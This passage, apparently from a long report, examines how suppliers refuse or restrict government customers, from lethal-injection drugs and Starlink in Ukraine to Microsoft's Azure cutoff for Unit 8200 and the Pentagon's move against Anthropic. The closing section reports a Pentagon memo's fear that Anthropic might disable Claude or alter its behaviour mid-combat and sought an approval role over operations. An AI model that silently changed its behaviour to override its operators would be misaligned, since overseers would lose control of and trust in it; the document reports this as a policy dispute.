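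Maven continued without Google. The Pentagon had nine months' notice before the contract ended, and other contractors, notably Palantir, took on the work. In May 2024 the Army awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which combines drone video with other intelligence, and a year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. The protest may have delayed some of the early work, but the project evidently kept growing.

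According to a National Law Review article, the Pentagon concluded from the episode that it could not build an AI strategy on voluntary cooperation. That is plausible, but the article cites no official who said so, and the Pentagon kept relying mostly on willing suppliers for another seven years.

On 4 February 2025 Google rewrote its AI principles and dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance. In a post explaining the change, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should work with governments to protect people and support national security. The new principles still refer to human oversight, international law and human rights, but they do not rule out any category of product. In 2019, despite the employee protests of the time, Leung had predicted that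 researchers' influence over AI firms would shrink and that some firms would willingly sell to the state. Google has since moved in that direction.

### How many suppliers have to refuse

A simple model helps explain why these refusals did so little. Suppose *n* firms can make what the government wants, and each refuses with probability *p*, independently of the others. The government is blocked only if they all refuse, which has probability *pⁿ*. If each firm is as likely to refuse as to accept, the government has a 50% chance of being blocked with one possible supplier and about a 6% chance with four. With the 17 firms that made polystyrene in 1965, the chance would have been less than one in 100,000.

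This model's weakness is that it assumes firms' refusals are independent. Firms in one industry often answer to the same regulator, hire from the same workforce and face the same campaigners, so whatever makes one refuse is likely to affect the rest.

Suppose there is an even chance that a scandal will turn the public against a product. Each firm has a 90% chance of refusing if that happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Each firm still refuses half the time overall, but the chance that all four refuse is now half of 0.9⁴ plus half of 0.1⁴, or about 33%.

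| Possible suppliers | Chance all refuse, if independent | Chance all refuse, with a shared scandal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 4 | 6% | 33% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 22% |

Shared pressure also makes it more likely that every firm will sell. In this example, the chance that none of the four refuses is also 33%, compared with 6% if they decide independently. A government that is an important customer for the whole industry can push firms toward selling by punishing the first one to refuse.

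One firm's refusal can also make a rival more likely to accept, because the contract is still available. OpenAI, for example, announced its agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's move against Anthropic. The model also assumes that every supplier is equally good and that the government needs only one. A single small seller can supply a few grams of a chemical, but a government that wants thousands of engines needs a firm with a large factory.

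### Drug makers and executions

The makers of drugs for lethal injection came much closer to refusing together. Most American executions in 2010 began with sodium thiopental, an anaesthetic. Its only American manufacturer, Hospira, planned to move production to Italy, where the authorities wanted assurances that the drug would not be used in executions. Hospira could not give those assurances and stopped making the drug in January 2011. States switched to pentobarbital, which the Danish company Lundbeck sold as an epilepsy treatment under the name Nembutal.

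Lundbeck could not simply refuse to sell to prisons, because it never had. Prisons bought the drug from wholesalers and pharmacies, which had bought it from Lundbeck's distributors. The company first asked prisons to stop, and they ignored it. In July 2011 it changed how it distributed the drug:

- A single distributor, Cardinal Health, replaced the several that Lundbeck had used before, and sent the drug directly to the final buyer.
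- Lundbeck reviewed each order and denied the drug to prisons in states that carried out lethal injections.
- Each buyer signed a form promising not to use the drug for executions or resell it for that purpose.

This "drop-ship" method was already common for expensive cancer drugs, and drug makers sent about 9% of their products that way, according to Pharmaceutical Processing World. Lundbeck's chief executive, Ulf Wiinberg, said the company could not guarantee that the method would work. That December, Lundbeck sold the drug to Akorn, an Illinois company, which promised in writing not to sell it for executions. But the Center for Public Integrity reported that states had stocked up before the restrictions began.

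Lundbeck acted after months of pressure from campaigners such as Reprieve, a human rights group in London. The Hindu reports that investors also pressed it, though Wiinberg denied this in an interview excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Executions were also a tiny market for any drug company compared with hospitals and the public, so refusing cost very little.

European governments made refusal compulsory for some exporters. Britain banned the export of pentobarbital and two other execution drugs to the United States in April 2011. In December, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 1352/2011* (2011) extended the Union's rules on trade in goods for torture and execution to short- and intermediate-acting barbiturate anaesthetics, including thiopental and pentobarbital. Exporters now needed permission for each sale outside the Union, and national authorities could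 refuse it if they thought the drug would be used to kill prisoners.

The Commission did not impose a full ban because hospitals use the same drugs (Carreau, 2012, *European Union tightens rules on export of death drug*). Reprieve wanted the rule to cover any drug that might be used in an execution, since a state could otherwise switch to one not on the list. The rule also did not cover Lundbeck's pentobarbital, which the company made in Kansas, so Lundbeck's own distribution controls mattered more for that drug. A 2019 regulation replaced the rule but kept the licensing requirement.

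Other manufacturers copied Lundbeck. In May 2016 Pfizer, which had bought Hospira, put similar controls on seven drugs, and by then more than 20 American and European companies had restrictions of some kind. Courts occasionally enforced them. In July 2018 a Nevada judge stopped an execution hours before it was due, after the manufacturer Alvogen complained that the state had bought its sedative through a distributor without revealing the purpose.

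### Executions after the refusals

Executions fell after 2010, according to data from the Death Penalty Information Center, which is critical of how states use capital punishment. Drug shortages were only one cause of the decline.

| Year | Executions | Year | Executions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 98 | 2018 | 25 |
| 2010 | 46 | 2019 | 22 |
| 2011 | 43 | 2020 | 17 |
| 2012 | 43 | 2021 | 11 |
| 2013 | 39 | 2022 | 18 |
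| 2014 | 35 | 2023 | 24 |
| 2015 | 28 | 2024 | 25 |
| 2016 | 20 | 2025 | 47 |
| 2017 | 23 | 2026 (to 19 November) | 39 |

The number of executions had already fallen by more than half between 1999 and 2010, before any manufacturer imposed controls. Juries were also imposing far fewer death sentences, which fell from 315 in 1996 to 78 in 2011, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Entries tagged with “Year End Report”*, and to 30 in 2016.

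There were 26 fewer executions in 2016 than in 2010, and Texas, which had pentobarbital throughout, accounts for 10 of that drop. Florida executed only one person in 2016, partly because the Supreme Court had struck down its sentencing law that January, as Nonprofit Quarterly (2016) notes. The pandemic kept the number of executions down in 2020 and 2021. Law360's *Executions Rose In 2024 As Death Penalty Support Wanes* (2025) links governors' moratoriums in six states to problems with execution methods, especially the supply of drugs, but California's governor, for one, had objected to the death penalty itself.

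The effect of the refusals is much clearer in individual states. Ohio executed eight people in 2010 and none in 2016. It has executed nobody since July 2018 and still could not get drugs for executions in January 2026, according to Death Penalty Focus' *Eighteen executions are scheduled this year, beginning this month* (2026). Its governor, Mike DeWine, has said he fears that if the state misused manufacturers' products, they would stop selling it medicines for its hospitals and other patients. That fear gave the companies more leverage than withholding one drug would have. Louisiana went 15 years without an execution and South Carolina went 13, at least partly because they could not get drugs.

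### How states got around the refusals

States first looked for sellers that the manufacturers did not control. A compounding pharmacy mixes drugs to order from raw ingredients, so it does not need a finished product from Lundbeck or Pfizer and has signed none of their forms. Texas has used compounded pentobarbital since 2013. A single-drug execution typically takes about five grams, so the 12 that states carried out with pentobarbital by 19 November 2026 required roughly 60 grams, excluding any spare doses, an amount one small pharmacy could supply.

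The campaigners who had persuaded the large companies could also put pressure on a pharmacy, so many states passed laws to keep suppliers' names secret. Death Penalty News (2016) reports that these laws followed the manufacturers' withdrawal, and states argued that suppliers would otherwise face threats and harassment. In the model, secrecy weakens the shared pressure that makes firms refuse together. South Carolina, for example, could not find a seller for years. It passed a secrecy law in May 2023, announced that September that it had pentobarbital, and resumed executions a year later. Secrecy also makes it harder for prisoners to find out whether a drug is pure or properly made.

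Some states changed drugs. In 2017, Florida adopted the anaesthetic etomidate over the objections of Janssen, whose scientists had discovered it. Others adopted methods that need no drugs. Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen gas in January 2024. In March 2025, Louisiana used nitrogen in its first execution after a long pause, and South Carolina used a firing squad. Idaho made the firing squad its main method on 1 July 2026, after spending almost $1 million on a new chamber, according to the Death Penalty Information Center (2026).

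These alternatives can fail in court. In June 2026 a federal judge held that Alabama's nitrogen procedure was unconstitutionally cruel and barred the state from using it on Jeffery Lee. Alabama executed him by lethal injection in September instead.

In fact, every execution in 2026 up to 19 November was by injection, as the Death Penalty Information Center's *Execution List 2026* (2026) records.

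| First or only drug | Executions | States |
|---|---|---|
| Etomidate | 20 | Florida |
| Pentobarbital | 12 | Texas, Arizona, Indiana, Tennessee |
| Midazolam | 7 | Oklahoma, Alabama |

The recent rise in executions owes more to Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, than to any change by drug companies. Florida executed one person in 2024 and 19 in 2025, which accounts for 18 of the 22 additional executions nationwide. Axios' *America is seeing an uptick in executions* (2026) reports that DeSantis has been signing death warrants at a pace unseen in decades, mostly for people sentenced long ago. President Trump has also told his attorney general to make sure that states have enough execution drugs.

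The drug manufacturers achieved more than Ford or Google did. They delayed executions in several states by years and forced other states to pay for new methods or buy drugs in secret. But they could not stop a state that was determined to continue, because it needed very little of the drug and could use a substitute that no hospital would accept.

### Amazon's halt on police face recognition

Three technology companies announced limits on the sale or use of face recognition in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd in Minneapolis. IBM said on 8 June that it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition software. On 10 June Amazon barred the police from using its product, Rekognition, for a year. Microsoft said the next day that it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it. Public pressure probably explains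 the timing, since researchers had reported years earlier that such systems made more mistakes with darker-skinned faces, and civil rights groups had been asking Amazon to stop selling to the police since 2018.

Amazon said it hoped a one-year halt would give Congress time to write rules. Congress did not write any, and in May 2021 the company extended the halt indefinitely.

Three well-known companies had now refused, but police departments had other suppliers. NEC and Idemia had sold face recognition to governments for years, and Clearview AI offered searches of billions of photographs that it had copied from the internet. Clearview sold mainly to law enforcement, so it had little to fear from a consumer boycott. The companies under the most public pressure needed police customers least. In 2019, San Francisco had instead forbidden its own agencies, including the police, to use face recognition.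 The ban covered only one city, but it prevented police there from replacing Amazon with another supplier.

### Telenor's exit from Myanmar

Leaving a country is harder when a company owns infrastructure that will keep working after it goes. Telenor, a Norwegian company whose largest shareholder is the state, ran a mobile network in Myanmar with about 18 million customers. After the army seized power in February 2021, officials pressed Telenor to switch on equipment that would let them intercept calls and messages. Telenor said this would violate European sanctions and it could not keep operating in Myanmar on those terms.

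In July 2021 Telenor agreed to sell its Myanmar business to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company, for $105 million. Myanmar's authorities approved the sale only after M1 took on a local partner, Shwe Byain Phyu, which ended up with a majority of the shares. The sale closed in March 2022. The United States imposed sanctions on Shwe Byain Phyu in January 2024 over its links to the military.

The buyers got the customer records along with the masts and exchanges. The records included call histories, which could reveal who had contacted whom before and after the coup. In 2021, 474 civil society groups from Myanmar complained through a Dutch research organisation that Telenor had not done enough to protect its customers from this danger.

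Telenor's options were all bad. If it had stayed and kept refusing to turn on the interception equipment, the army could have arrested its local employees or seized the network. If it had shut the network down, millions of people would have lost phone service during a violent crackdown. Deleting the records would have broken the terms of its licence and might also have put staff at risk. Selling meant that Telenor's own engineers would not have to turn on the equipment, but it gave the network and records to owners much less likely to resist the army.

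## Control through the running of a service

A company that runs a service, as Telenor did in Myanmar, stays involved for as long as the customer uses it, unlike a company that sells a missile, which loses control of it on delivery.

A supplier that runs a service may be able to observe what the customer does, alter the product while the customer is using it, or cut the customer off. It can have one of these abilities without the others. Suppose a firm hosts a navy's files in its data centre, and the navy encrypts them with its own keys. The firm can see how much the navy stores and when it connects, but it cannot read the files. It can still slow the service down or end it. If the navy installs the same software on its own isolated servers, the firm can neither observe the navy's use nor cut it off, although the navy will eventually want an update from the firm.

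OpenAI kept some of each ability by running its models for the Pentagon on its own cloud, while Anthropic had almost no such ability over the copies of Claude already running in classified systems.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink is a satellite internet service run by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Ukraine's government asked for it two days after Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022, and terminals arrived within days. Soldiers soon used it to communicate, direct artillery and watch drone video.

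SpaceX can learn a good deal about how people use Starlink without reading their messages. The network must locate a terminal to aim a satellite beam at it, and a series of positions gives the terminal's speed. A terminal that covers three kilometres in a minute is travelling at 180 kilometres an hour, so it is more likely to be on a drone than on a lorry. SpaceX can then refuse service in a particular area, above a particular speed or to a particular terminal.

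The best-known story about this power concerns Ukraine's attempt to attack the Russian fleet with sea drones in 2022. According to Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, the Ukrainians wrongly thought coverage extended to Crimea, then asked Musk to enable it for the attack, and he did not. Isaacson's biography, published in September 2023, had reported that Musk secretly told engineers to turn off coverage near Crimea while the drones were on their way. TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout* quotes the post in which Isaacson soon corrected this.

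The corrected accounts still differ slightly. According to the *Washington Post*'s correction, which appears in The Daily Wire's *Author corrects reporting on Elon Musk cutting Ukraine's access to Starlink*, Musk had "already disabled" coverage within 100 kilometres of the coast before the attack began. Musk says SpaceX had never activated it there. Either way, he refused a request to extend the service rather than switching it off during an attack. He said agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war" (Fortune, 2023). He later added that American sanctions on Crimea prevented him from turning the service on without government approval, and that he would have done so if the president had told him to.

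There is better evidence that Musk cut off coverage elsewhere. In July 2025 Reuters reported that he had ordered an engineer in September 2022 to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to recapture (Deccan Herald, *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory*, 2025). Reuters cited three people familiar with the command. According to Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022*, troops lost communications, drones lost their connections and artillery units struggled to aim. A Ukrainian military official said an attempt to surround Russian forces at Beryslav failed as a result, though Ukraine later retook the town. SpaceX called the Reuters report inaccurate. The sources are anonymous, but there were several of them, and Ukrainian officials separately confirmed failures near the front. If the sources are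 right, Musk did at Kherson roughly what Isaacson mistakenly said he did at Crimea.

During these events SpaceX had no contract with the Pentagon that settled how Ukraine could use Starlink. Donors, allied governments and SpaceX itself shared the cost, and in autumn 2022 the company asked the Pentagon to take over the funding. In February 2023 Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said the company had acted to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine but withheld the terms. According to Isaacson, SpaceX also began selling the US government a military version called Starshield, which let officials decide how Ukraine and others could use it.

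Russian troops were using Starlink too, with terminals obtained through other countries. SpaceX could not turn off coverage where they were fighting without also cutting off Ukrainian units a few kilometres away, which relied on the same beams. By January 2026 Russia was putting terminals on attack drones. SpaceX imposed a speed limit, then worked with Ukraine's defence ministry on a "white list" of approved terminals. The ministry chose which terminals to approve, and SpaceX controlled the connections. Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister, said in early February that the first terminals on the list were working, that the Russian ones were blocked, and that the list was processed once a day.

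Ukraine had much less say over Starshield. NV's *SpaceX restricts Starlink use on Ukrainian military drones, disrupting missions* (2026) describes how a new speed limit of 100 miles an hour on military terminals disrupted several drone missions on the night of 14 October 2026. Ukrainian officials said SpaceX had given no warning. Musk replied that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, and that the US military "and ultimately POTUS" decided any limits. Meduza's *Starshield systems are owned and controlled by the U.S. government* (2026) also quotes him as saying that commercial Starlink is only for civilian or defensive use.

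It is still unclear who ordered the limit. Reuters' unnamed sources said the order came from inside the White House, and one senior official said it did not come from President Trump. Axios' sources denied that the administration was involved. Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink’s operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026) summarises both accounts and adds that Ukrainian media reported full service again on the morning of 15 October. Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, were in a serious quarrel at the time, so Ukrainians had reason to suspect political pressure, but no published evidence establishes it.

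Zelensky has said that his defence ministry asked for American approval, and more than $1 billion, to use Starlink for defence on Russian territory (UNITED24 Media: *Ukraine Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*). Khimich expects no quick end to the dispute over military use (*The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis*, 2026). Ukraine has few alternatives. In April 2025, Eutelsat, Starlink's main European competitor, had fewer than 1,000 terminals there, compared with about 50,000 for Starlink.

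### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft knew much less about its customer than SpaceX knew about its own. Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's electronic intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to the NSA. Its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021, and the unit then began moving large amounts of intelligence to Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. On 6 August 2025, the *Guardian*, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the material included recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls. Before it used Azure, the unit could store only the calls of tens of thousands of suspects.

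+972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli intelligence. Three intelligence sources said Unit 8200 had used the recordings to plan air strikes in Gaza, while several said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. The documents suggest that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, but do not show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

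Three months earlier, Microsoft (2025) had announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It had interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents, but admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers or how the Israeli government used other companies' clouds. Its review therefore provided little evidence about most of what the army might have been doing.

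The new allegations concerned Microsoft's own data centres, and the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. Even there, the investigators did not open the customer's files. Microsoft says it does not read customers' content in such investigations, to protect their privacy. The investigators reviewed Microsoft's accounts, internal documents and messages, which supported parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

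On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled specific storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He thanked the *Guardian* and acknowledged that some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain because of its privacy commitments.

Microsoft's leaders may have known little about the recordings, but employees closer to the project had strong hints. An Israeli intelligence source told the reporters that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to learn exactly what the data was. But the unit had told them that it was running out of space for audio files, and the source thought the purpose was obvious. Microsoft denied knowing about the surveillance. The Israeli army said the company had not worked with it on storing or processing data,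 which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found in its own records.

The unit had probably moved the recordings by the time Microsoft acted. Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprint of the *Guardian*'s report, describes a collection of up to 8,000 terabytes that the unit apparently moved out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. A connection running at 100 gigabits a second could transfer that much in about a week. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put the data on Amazon's cloud, but neither Amazon nor the army commented, so its location is uncertain. If the unit stores it there under the Nimbus contract, Amazon has reportedly given up the right to block the unit's use of its technology as Microsoft did.

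The withdrawal was also narrow. Amnesty International pointed out that Microsoft was still supplying other products to the defence ministry, including for military purposes. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, reported that the company had given the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms, and that Covington's factual findings had not changed. Microsoft promised to conduct closer reviews before signing national security contracts and to provide an anonymous channel for employees to report concerns. In December 2025, its shareholders had rejected a proposal for an assessment of its human rights checks, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026).

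Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026) reports that the head of Microsoft's Israeli business has since left because of the investigation, and that ministries are moving their systems to Amazon and Google. The ministries' move is only partly a response to the withdrawal, because Amazon and Google had already won the Nimbus contract over Microsoft in 2021.

### Paragon and Italy

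Paragon Solutions, an Israeli company bought by an American investment firm in December 2024, sells governments a program called Graphite that secretly breaks into phones. Paragon's terms forbade customers from targeting journalists or activists.

On 31 January 2025 WhatsApp said that someone had used Paragon's spyware to target about 90 WhatsApp users. They included Francesco Cancellato, who edits the Italian news site Fanpage, and Luca Casarini, a founder of a group that rescues migrants at sea. Within a week, newspapers reported that Paragon had ended its contracts with Italy because Italy had broken the terms. An Italian minister then told parliament that the contracts were still in force. Later that month, according to Italian officials, the two sides agreed to suspend the service.

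In June, COPASIR, the parliamentary committee that oversees Italy's intelligence agencies, reported that the agencies had lawfully used Graphite on Casarini and a colleague. It found no evidence that they had used it on Cancellato. The committee also reported that every use of Graphite creates a log entry that the customer cannot delete, but that the log is on the customer's server, where Paragon cannot read it.

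Paragon said it had offered the Italian government and parliament a way to find out whether anyone had used its system against Cancellato, and had ended the contracts when the authorities chose not to proceed. Italy's intelligence department replied that it had rejected the offer because it would not let a foreign company inspect such secret systems. It also denied that Paragon had ended the contracts on its own, saying the two sides had decided jointly.

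Days later Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported traces of Paragon's Graphite on the iPhone of another Fanpage journalist, Ciro Pellegrino. It did not identify the government responsible, so the public evidence shows that someone used Graphite against a journalist but does not establish that Italy did.

Italy's objection to Paragon's offer was reasonable, because a list of an intelligence agency's targets is among its most sensitive secrets. But the objection left Paragon unable to check compliance with its ban on targeting journalists, and outside investigators had to discover the possible breaches. Paragon had much more control through its power to end the service. Phone makers and WhatsApp keep repairing the flaws that spyware exploits, so the spyware will probably soon stop working for a customer who no longer receives new versions.

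| Service | Could the supplier observe use? | Could it alter the service? | Could it cut the customer off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial Starlink in Ukraine | Locations and speeds | Yes, by area, speed or terminal | Yes |
| Starshield in Ukraine | Probably the same | Yes, but Musk says US officials set the limits | Yes, with the same qualification |
| Azure for Unit 8200 | Storage use and business records, but not content under Microsoft's own rules | Yes | Yes |
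| Microsoft software on Israel's own servers | No | Mainly through updates | Much harder |
| Graphite in Italy | Not without Italy's consent | Yes, through updates | Yes |

### Licences and purchases of satellite pictures

Governments can take some of these abilities for themselves. An American company that photographs the Earth from space needs a licence from the Commerce Department, and the government can reserve the right to restrict what the satellite photographs or whom the company may supply, a power known as shutter control. Under rules adopted in 2020, the department reserves this right only over satellites whose pictures have no close foreign equivalent. Blocking an American company would achieve little if its customer could buy the same picture from a French company.

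The US government has found it easier to buy satellite pictures than to forbid them. When the United States began bombing Afghanistan in October 2001, the Pentagon's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to pictures of the country from Ikonos, then the sharpest commercial imaging satellite. It paid about $1.9 million for the first month and renewed the deal until early December. Officials said they needed the pictures, while critics thought the aim was to stop journalists from seeing the damage. The purchase served both purposes and avoided the press freedom lawsuit that news organisations might have brought against a shutter control order.

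In March 2025 the United States government used its position as a customer to cut off Ukraine's access to commercial satellite pictures. It bought the pictures from Maxar, an American company, and shared them with allies through an online service. After Trump and Zelensky argued in the Oval Office, Washington suspended Ukraine's accounts, along with other intelligence sharing. Maxar confirmed the suspension and said the government had made the decision. The administration restored intelligence sharing on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a ceasefire.

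The 2001 purchase kept the Ikonos images from every other buyer, while the 2025 suspension affected one recipient of images that Washington had already paid for. Ukraine could still turn to European suppliers. ICEYE, a Finnish company whose radar satellites can take images through cloud, had supplied it since 2022 under a deal that a Ukrainian charity paid for.

### Government versions and foreign clouds

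A government can also ask for its own version of a service, as the United States did with Starshield. This reduces the risk that a company's owner will change his mind during an operation. But for Ukraine, it meant that officials in Washington could impose limits that had previously been up to Musk.

Other American allies have similar worries about cloud computing. In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, and in May the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court, but this does not explain what happened to Khan's own account. The court nevertheless decided that autumn to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product.

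In June 2025 a French senator asked Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that the company would never give French citizens' data to the US government without France's agreement. Carniaux, under oath, said he could not, but added that it had never happened. A 2018 American law lets courts order American companies to hand over data they control, even if they store it abroad.

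Sanctions imposed outside the United States can also lead an American company to cut off a customer. In July 2025 Microsoft abruptly stopped serving Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because the European Union had imposed sanctions on it. India had not adopted those sanctions. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the service within days.

Some governments have begun to replace their providers. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving more than 40,000 official mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source software in October 2025. Moving an entire government's computing is much harder, and European providers had only about 15% of Europe's cloud market that year. Changing suppliers also does not free a customer from a government that has authority over both the old supplier and the new one. Israeli ministries that replace Microsoft with Google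 are less exposed to Microsoft's policies, but the US government can still impose rules on both companies.

According to +972 Magazine, an Israeli Justice Ministry opinion warned in 2022 that European human rights laws might lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. Unit 8200 went ahead with Azure anyway. Microsoft later applied its own terms of service without a court order.

### Private decisions in wartime

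Many people object to a private operator deciding whether a military operation can go ahead. Before Isaacson's correction, Pringle (2023) reported that Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Zelensky, had blamed Musk for letting the Russian fleet survive to fire missiles at Ukrainian cities. In the corrected account, Musk did not sabotage the operation, but he did turn down the request. The commentator Kennedy argues in *Isaacson's screw-up over Crimea will hurt his book* that Musk was still "freelancing his own foreign policy" against American interests. Voters cannot remove Musk, and he did not have to explain his decision to a legislature or a court.

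This objection is strong for Kherson, where, according to Reuters, soldiers had planned around a service that disappeared during their advance. It is weaker for Crimea. Once the Ukrainians had made their request, Musk would have influenced the battle whether he agreed or refused, and the American government should have decided whether to help attack a nuclear power's fleet. The main failure was that nobody had settled in advance who would make that decision. Musk could have referred the request to Washington, and the Pentagon could have negotiated terms months earlier.

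Giving the decision to a government does not make anyone answer for it either. Seven weeks after the speed limit of October 2026, no official had publicly admitted ordering it. An elected government has a better claim than a company to make such decisions, but that claim is much weaker when the public cannot find out who made them.

The main reply to the objection is that a supplier who can see abuse and stop it shares responsibility if it carries on. A Lawfare analysis of Microsoft's withdrawal argues that technology companies now have "kill switches" over state surveillance, and that this power brings responsibilities. A missile maker can say that it could do nothing after delivery. Microsoft could not say the same once it had good evidence of what the data was, because it was storing the data, charging for it every month and able to stop.

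Making responsibility depend on what a supplier has seen can reward it for seeing as little as possible. Microsoft's refusal to read customers' files protects hospitals and law firms as well as spies, and a company that searched everyone's files for abuses would itself be conducting a kind of mass surveillance. A better test is what the supplier could have learned without reading the files. For example, when an intelligence unit asks for room to store a million calls an hour, the supplier can ask whose calls they are before signing the contract.

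The supplier's knowledge also affects which of its powers it can fairly use. SpaceX can see that a terminal is moving quickly near the front, but not whether the drone carrying it has a bomb or is looking for wounded soldiers, so it is badly placed to judge individual missions. Microsoft's decision is easier to defend because it had weeks to examine a continuing programme and let its customer respond, although the delay gave Unit 8200 time to move its recordings. A supplier could reduce that problem by requiring the customer to preserve disputed data during an investigation, but an intelligence agency that could switch to another cloud provider would have little reason to agree.

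## Excluding a supplier that refuses: Anthropic and the Pentagon

If the Pentagon no longer trusted Anthropic, it could have stopped buying from the company, which offered to help it move to another supplier. Officials instead tried to bar Anthropic from all federal work and from doing business with any company that sold to the military. Two federal courts then reviewed much the same decision and disagreed about whether it was lawful.

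### From a security clearance to an ultimatum

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top-secret facility clearance. In June 2025, officials approved Claude for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified work. In July, Anthropic won its two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August the General Services Administration arranged to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. Anthropic's two limits, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance, applied throughout this period. No supply-chain risk from the company appears in the Pentagon's records before 2 March 2026.

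The disagreement started that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. From 4 December, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. In January Amodei wrote that his proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations.

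The two sides were also arguing in public. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for firm limits on using AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he discussed the subject with the *New York Times* in February. Hegseth issued his "any lawful use" memorandum, and news reports quoted him as saying the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In their emails, both negotiators complained about the publicity.

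On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and told him that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable". He did not suggest that Claude was insecure. But he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act against it. Amodei refused on 26 February, saying publicly that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

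### The February orders and the March designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

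This last order also covered work unrelated to the military. Suppose a software firm uses Claude in a maintenance program for the Army and in a payroll program for supermarkets. A supply-chain designation can keep Claude out of the Army's program. Under Hegseth's post, the firm would also have to stop using Claude for the supermarkets if it wanted to keep the Army as a customer. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute gave Hegseth this power, but as of late August he had not withdrawn the order.

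Civilian agencies started to comply the same day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor). The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used the company's models.

The formal paperwork came afterwards. Michael completed a four-page memo on the risks on Monday 2 March. Hegseth signed determinations under two statutes the next day, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." A day later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days.

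Officials more typically give the "supply-chain risk" label to companies they suspect of ties to adversarial governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026). *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) calls the label's use against Anthropic unprecedented.

### The Pentagon's reasons

Michael argued in his memo that a manageable business negotiation had gradually become an "unacceptable national security threat". He wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate, and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat if it thought the military had crossed one of its limits. The Pentagon, he argued, would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

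He listed several things that had raised the risk. Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law. It had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". It had used the negotiations for publicity and become increasingly hostile in the press. Its leaders had also questioned the use of Claude during active military operations, which Michael thought the existing contract clearly permitted.

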